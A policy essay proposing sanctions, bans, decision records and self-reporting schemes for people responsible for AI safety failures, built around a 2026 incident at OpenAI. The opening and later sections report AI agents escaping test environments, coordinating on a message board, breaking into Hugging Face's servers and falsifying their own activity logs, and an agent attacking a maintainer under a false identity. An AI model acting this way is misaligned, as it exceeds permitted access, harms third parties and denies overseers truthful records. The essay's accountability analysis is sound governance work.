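An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps on its own. OpenAI was giving its agents hacking problems in test environments that should have had no open access to the internet. The agents found ways out, swapped tips on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for the answers. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an expert group that the UN General Assembly set up.

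An investigator would need to know who saw what and when to judge fault. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
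| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the message board and decided that the tests could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed after repairs |
| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI's investigators to the agents, and they made the connection to Hugging Face |
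| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings contributed to the incident. It also had not used its automated monitoring of models' reasoning on these tests, though it used it on much of its other work. It estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

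In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew the immediate lesson that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object that the panel treats a corporate failure as a technical mystery and sidelines corporate liability. Both explanations could be right, because even if training gave the agents bad goals, people decided how to monitor them and whether to let the tests continue.

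Nobody appears to have lost a job or pay over the incident, and OpenAI's account mentions no discipline. About ten weeks after the disclosure, the company dismissed three safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to the incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

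More facts may emerge. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research examined how the models behaved, but METR's review was brief and not a full search for root causes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

### Sanctions for three degrees of fault

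The table lists proposed sanctions for three cases. The first is the OpenAI incident, which is assumed to be an honest error, although no published investigation has settled who was at fault. The other two are hypothetical and describe no real person.

| | OpenAI incident, as an honest error | Hypothetical: manager overrides a written warning | Hypothetical: executive signs a false safety report |
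|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | None on individuals | Loss of the bonus and half of other unvested shares; a bar | Loss of the bonus and all unvested shares; a fine; a bar |
| Length of bar | None | Three years | Ten years |
| Scope of bar | None | Approving, running or supervising safety tests and launches at any frontier developer | For five years, all work for frontier developers, including unpaid advice; then the same scope as the manager's bar |
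| Decision-maker | The company, with an outside investigator | A regulator's independent tribunal | A jury on the facts and the fine; a judge on the bar |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not, before anyone finds fault | More likely than not that the manager saw the risk and disregarded it | More likely than not that the executive knew the report was false or deliberately avoided finding out |
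| Route back | Not needed | Can apply after 18 months; a year of supervised practice | Can apply after five years; two years of supervised practice |

### The incident as an honest error

OpenAI's staff may not have had a clear safety rule to violate. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment (model behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) when it appears in training or testing. After the incident, OpenAI began writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An employee who ignored that instruction would be much easier to fault than the staff who were on call on 27 June.

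The Office of Research Integrity's tests for honest error also favour those staff. Their decision was plausible, because an agent working on a hacking problem is supposed to do things that look suspicious. Different people missed the significance of the evidence in May, June and early July, which points to a poor process more than to one careless employee. Barring them would therefore prevent very little, because a replacement with the same information and unclear rules would probably have made the same decision. This means *s* in the incapacitation formula is close to zero.

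The company should still establish what each person knew. But it has an interest in calling every mistake honest, because that also protects its executives. An outside investigator should therefore see the underlying messages and logs. If the investigator found that someone had understood the danger and hidden it, the case would belong in a different column of the table.

The executive in charge of the tests would bear more responsibility. British regulators would ask whether that person took reasonable steps, such as checking that someone had considered monitoring for tests with reduced safeguards. If nobody had, a fine like the one imposed on Abarca at TSB might be appropriate, but a ban would be hard to justify without evidence that the executive was unfit for the job.

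### Hypothetical: a manager overrides a written warning

Suppose an engineer writes to a manager that agents have escaped from a test environment. A company rule requires the manager to pause the run. The manager suspects the engineer is right but lets the run continue, because a pause would delay the launch and cost the manager a $4 million bonus.

The proposed three-year bar removes the power that the manager misused but still allows the manager to do technical work. The NRC gave David Huey the same length of time for deliberately breaking a staffing rule, and it is long enough to cover several model launches. A lifetime bar would be excessive for someone who did not lie, and a tribunal might refuse to impose it.

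Suppose the manager has $8 million in other unvested shares and earns $1 million a year less without authority over tests. The manager then loses the $4 million bonus, $4 million in shares and $3 million in pay, a total of $11 million. Losing this much deters the violation if the chance of detection exceeds 36%. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that one in three corporate frauds comes to light in normal times, which is slightly below that threshold. Detection should be more likely here because the engineer has a copy of the warning. The company should also hold back the bonus for several years so that it can still be cancelled.

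The tribunal should be independent of both the company and the regulator's investigators. Wells Fargo's directors relied on managers who told them there was no reason to cut anyone's pay, and Lewis Strauss voted on Oppenheimer's clearance after pressing for his removal. The rule should explicitly cover recklessness. The NRC's rule requires actual knowledge, which helped Geisen overturn his ban.

The regulator could remove the manager's authority over tests immediately, but an independent judge should review the evidence within 30 days. Geisen served nearly 44 months of a ban before a board lifted it. Any time served under a temporary order should count towards the three years.

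To return early, the manager would have to show good conduct since the violation and accept a monitor whom the regulator chooses and the company pays. The monitor would review every launch decision for a year. The company should also stop tying the manager's bonus, and any successor's, to the launch date.

### Hypothetical: an executive signs a false safety report

In this case an executive knows that a model failed a required test but signs a report telling the regulator that it passed. The false report deserves a heavier sanction than the manager's decision because a regulator can't act on a danger that an executive hides. British regulators made a similar distinction when they banned Staley for misleading them but only fined Abarca.

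An occupational bar on a laboratory executive has to cover private companies and advisory work. Elizabeth Holmes's bar did not cover private companies, so she could remain chief executive of Theranos. An executive who controls a laboratory through special shares should also have to transfer the voting rights to an independent trustee while the bar lasts. Otherwise the executive could still choose the people who run the company.

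A ten-year ban would match Holmes's and be twice as long as the one the NRC first gave Geisen. After the first five years, the executive could return to unrelated work at a laboratory and could apply to regain authority over tests. In deciding that application, the judge should consider the executive's conduct since the order but not require a confession, because that would penalize people who still dispute the verdict. Once the executive returns, a reviewer should check every safety statement before the executive signs it. The reviewer should report to the regulator, because Tesla's own reviewers could hardly control Musk.

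The fine would have to reflect what the executive stood to gain. Suppose the launch adds $50 million to the value of the executive's shares and the chance of detection is one in three. To be deterred, the executive must expect to lose more than $150 million if caught. If the executive has to repay the $50 million gain, forfeits $40 million in unvested shares and loses $30 million in pay because of a bar, the total is $120 million. The fine would therefore have to exceed $30 million.

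A fine of that kind probably requires a jury trial under *Jarkesy*, and the same judge can then decide whether to impose the bar. Prosecutors might also bring a criminal case, in which they would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal proceedings can take years, so the bar should not have to wait for them.

### Named owners and review of the decision

All three sanctions depend on knowing who decided what. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that every consequential decision about a frontier AI system should have a named owner and be recorded before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. Someone would later add the outcome.

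An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary with the owner's name, but only the supervisor would see the names of those who objected, so that junior staff could object without being punished. All the laboratories would fund a pool that pays the supervisor. The supervisor could stop certain actions, such as the release of a model above a set level of capability. Laboratories could start publishing records immediately, but giving the supervisor the power to stop actions would require a contract and eventually a law.

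A serious bad outcome, or credible evidence of a flawed process, would trigger a public review. The reviewers would ask whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and avoided retaliating against critics. An owner who did all this would have a defence even if the decision turned out badly, but would lose it by ignoring a warning without giving a written reason.

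This fits the three cases well. On 27 June, the on-call staff would have recorded why they let the tests continue and what they knew about the events of May. In the first hypothetical, the unanswered warning would be the main evidence against the manager. In the second, the record would show which test results the executive had when signing.

The proposal has two weaknesses as a basis for sanctions if reviews mostly follow disasters: reckless decisions that happen to turn out well will go unpunished, and the chance of punishment may be too low to deter anyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the supervisor audit a sample of decisions to stop laboratories from manipulating figures on how long their reviews take. The supervisor should also use random audits to check the decisions themselves.

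Owners could also learn to write "risk considered and accepted" after every warning. Reviewers would then have to judge whether the reason was good, which is much harder than checking that one exists. They would need agreed technical standards to do this, and few exist for AI.

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that accountability needs consequences, including sanctions "where warranted", but do not set a scale of penalties. They also acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not establish that their measures will work.

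### What a ban could attach to

A regulator needs some practical means of keeping a barred person away from the work. There are four main candidates.

| A ban could attach to | How it would work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A personal licence | The person loses the licence, and no company may employ an unlicensed person for that work | No such licence exists, and the profession has not agreed on standards |
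| A named role | The person may not hold certain positions | The company can rename or abolish the position |
| A condition on the developer | The company may not let the person do specified work | Smaller and foreign companies may fall outside the rule |
| Access to models and computing power | Suppliers and employers close the person's accounts | It does not stop anyone from skipping a test or signing a false report |

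A condition on the developer is the best starting point. The NRC already uses this method to bar people who hold no licence. A similar rule for AI would not require the government to license a whole profession, which is what Sharma proposes. If 20,000 people worked at frontier developers and a regulator barred them at the rate FINRA bars brokers, it would bar about six people a year. Licensing 20,000 people mainly to exclude six a year would be wasteful, although a licence might have other benefits, such as giving engineers more power to refuse unsafe orders.

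AI developers do not need an operating licence like a nuclear plant's, but the law could directly forbid them from using a barred person's services. A daily fine would be a weak deterrent for the richest companies, so the regulator should also reject any required safety report that relies on a barred person's work, as the FDA can reject a disqualified investigator's data.

Named roles help identify who is responsible, but a ban should not depend on a job title. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. A ban on approving, running or supervising safety tests would still have applied after that change, while a ban on "leading the Preparedness team" would have had no effect.

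Access controls are a useful supplement to a ban. The laboratory could remove a barred manager's permission to start training runs or change test settings, and logs would show whether anyone restored it. For someone whose violation was starting a forbidden run, removing that permission might be the most important part of the order.

### When many people share a decision

Responsibility for an AI system often spreads across so many people that none of them seems to be at fault. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists this "problem of many hands" among four familiar barriers to accountability. Another is scapegoating, in which an organization shifts the blame to a convenient target. Requiring one named owner for each decision reduces the problem of many hands but may make scapegoating worse, especially if the owner is too junior to refuse.

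The owner should therefore be someone with real authority to stop the work, and should not be the only person at risk of sanction. Each contributor should sign for the facts they personally checked, which would avoid the vague signatures in Geisen's case. A tribunal could then sanction an engineer who falsified a result without punishing an owner who had good reason to rely on it.

The tribunal also should not divide one penalty among everyone involved. If seven people each gain $4 million from a violation and share a $14 million penalty, each pays only $2 million, so the violation is profitable even if detection is certain. Each person's sanction should depend on that person's own gain and culpability.

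### Fear and self-reporting

People who fear punishment may hide their mistakes, just as some doctors avoid risky patients to protect themselves. This objection is especially serious in AI, because laboratories still depend on people to recognize dangerous behaviour. Automated alerts pointed to the escaping agents on 27 June and 19 July, but people had to interpret the alerts, and on 27 June they let the tests continue. The Next Web overstates the case a little when it reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have found agents' escapes through manual audits and outside researchers, and never through automated detection.

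Employees may also know about an incident long before the public does. In another case, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, but unnamed employees acknowledged that they had known for weeks (Nolan, 2026).

Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

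Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and shares the safety lessons. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a violation from another source, it can still record a finding against the person. But it generally waives any fine or suspension if the person meets these conditions:

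- they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it
- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified
- the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, so people use the system. Evidence that it prevents accidents is weaker. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and navigation have improved too.

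In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory in aviation and promised confidentiality and protection from punishment in most cases. Reports in Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to a 2004 paper by an industry group, the Global Aviation Information Network. The new duty to report may explain part of that increase, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Still, it is hard to believe that controllers reported most of their mistakes before the change.

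Many incidents still go unreported. Australian Aviation's *ATSB finds major gap in aerial firefighting incident reporting* (2026) describes a survey of 149 aerial firefighting pilots by Australia's transport safety watchdog. Ninety-one said they had experienced an incident between 2017 and 2022, but only 52 of them (57%) said they had reported it. This is a small and specialized group, so the reporting rate may differ among airline pilots.

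The same watchdog publishes warnings about future dangers without naming their sources. One "experienced Air Traffic Controller" reported that a Sydney control unit was not ready for complex changes to its airspace. The changes took effect in July 2026, and Australian Aviation's *ATSB told Sydney ATCs ‘not ready’ for WSI airspace changes* (2026) covered the warning in August. A laboratory might launch a model just as quickly, so an AI scheme would need staff who can pass an urgent warning to someone with the power to stop the launch.

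An AI scheme could copy the FAA's main conditions. An independent body would receive the reports, and a person who reported an honest error or a negligent mistake within ten days would face no sanction. Recklessness and false records would remain punishable. The on-call staff of 27 June would have had good reason to report their doubts the next day. The executive who signed the false report could not have escaped sanction by confessing once investigators were close. Protection for people who report someone else's violation should have no deadline.

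Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, cites incident reporting in aviation and medicine as a practice to build on, but warns that existing methods may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. Pilots usually know when a near miss has happened, but engineers may not know what a model did, so self-reporting can't replace independent tests.

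### The loss of scarce expertise

A ban could make AI more dangerous if it removed someone who is unusually good at finding problems. In the earlier example, each year of a manager's bar prevented 0.2 violations. Suppose the same manager finds one dangerous fault every three years that everyone else would have missed. The bar would then leave about 0.33 more faults undetected each year while preventing 0.2 violations. If an undetected fault does as much harm as a violation, the bar does more harm than good.

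A narrower order, which lets the manager keep looking for faults but bars them from deciding whether a model is ready, avoids most of this loss. The FTC used a similar approach with Rellas, who could run another company as long as it had a proper security programme.

The argument is much weaker for the executive who signed a false report. A safety expert is valuable partly because others can trust their results. A laboratory gains little from employing someone if colleagues have to repeat all of that person's work.

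Sanctions could also discourage talented people from taking safety jobs, as Britain's senior managers regime may have done with technology specialists. A regulator could limit this effect by promising in writing that honest errors and unpopular findings will never lead to a sanction.

### Moving out of reach

A barred person might find similar work abroad, and a laboratory might move its riskiest tests there. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments can regulate only within their borders. In finance, nearly all of the high-risk brokers who left FINRA's system under pressure could still sell insurance. But moving to another country is a much bigger step than selling a different product, so probably fewer AI researchers would do it.

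Moving to a smaller domestic company may be an easier way to avoid a bar. If the bar applied only above the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, a sanctioned manager could join a company just below it and help it catch up. The bar should therefore also cover companies preparing to cross the threshold, and the contractors and evaluators that test models for frontier developers.

A government can extend a ban to some foreign work by setting conditions on access to its own market. For example, its regulator can reject any safety report that a barred person helped to prepare, whether that person ran the tests in California or Singapore. The order should also bind a developer's foreign subsidiaries. These rules would not affect a foreign laboratory that does not need access to the market, and only an agreement between governments could cover it.

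The five-year bar in the earlier example would prevent half a violation rather than one if half of the violations it prevented at home happened abroad instead. That might still be worthwhile when a single violation could cause a catastrophe. But if the barred person moved to a laboratory with weaker safeguards, the same violation could do more damage there, and the bar might increase the total risk.

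### Punishing dissent

The three dismissals at OpenAI show how hard it can be to tell legitimate discipline from retaliation. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Jasmine Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and had not removed when she asked.

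OpenAI denies punishing the three fired employees for their views. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also shared an internal memo that reads, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The three say their dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak.

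The public evidence does not settle who is right. A laboratory has good reasons to protect some information, since a leaked security flaw could help attackers. But it could also use a confidentiality rule to remove a critic. Either way, if staff believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an outside evaluator, they will tell evaluators less, and violations will be harder to detect.

The law could require a laboratory to give written reasons when it dismisses someone who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with an outside evaluator. An independent body would check the evidence and could order the company to reinstate the person. Staff should also have a list of regulators and evaluators to whom they can always disclose safety information, even if it is confidential. A dismissal should not automatically bar someone from the industry, because that would let a company end a critic's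 career in the whole field.

Regulators can abuse their powers too, as Oppenheimer's case shows. A bar should therefore require a specific violation, such as a skipped test or a false record, and never be based on a person's opinions or general character. The drawback is that a regulator couldn't exclude people who seem dangerous but have done nothing wrong. But a power to exclude people on suspicion would be especially easy to use against researchers who oppose a government's own AI projects.

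### AI agents that do the work

A barred person might direct AI agents to do the forbidden work. This could make bans much easier to evade than they were for brokers or nuclear engineers, because a barred manager who runs a project with ten agents instead of ten colleagues may have no witnesses.

Sanctioning the agent would not help. AI systems cannot go to prison or feel remorse, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, so a human has to answer for what they do. Drawing on 15 earlier papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals, they argue that some arrangements leave nobody who can be held accountable, however hard a regulator tries. They checked OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, for 20 such conditions and found 17. In one incident, an agent attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator.

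A regulator cannot enforce a ban against an operator it cannot find, so operators need to be identifiable before a violation occurs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. A separate system would record what each agent did, because agents in the OpenAI incident, they report, falsified their own activity logs.

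Companies are a long way from this. In a 2026 survey that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, 82% of organizations had found unapproved AI agents in use, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down agents they no longer needed. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough and may exaggerate the problem.

A laboratory that keeps a register of its AI agents and their owners could enforce an occupational ban from the day it began. It would find every agent the banned person owned and either shut it down or give it to a new owner, who would have to write a new purpose for it. The ban order should also prohibit directing an agent to do the forbidden work. The laboratory could then use its logs to find cases where an agent approved a test on a banned manager's instructions. The manager might still pass instructions through a willing colleague, who should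 also be sanctioned.

A register would do little to restrain a barred person outside the laboratory, because they could download an open model and run agents on rented computers under someone else's name. Those agents could write code or give advice, but they could not approve a launch at a laboratory that checked whose authority they were using. They also could not train a frontier model without enormous computing power, which is difficult to rent unnoticed. The bar would still protect the decisions that matter most, as long as laboratories keep a person responsible for each one.
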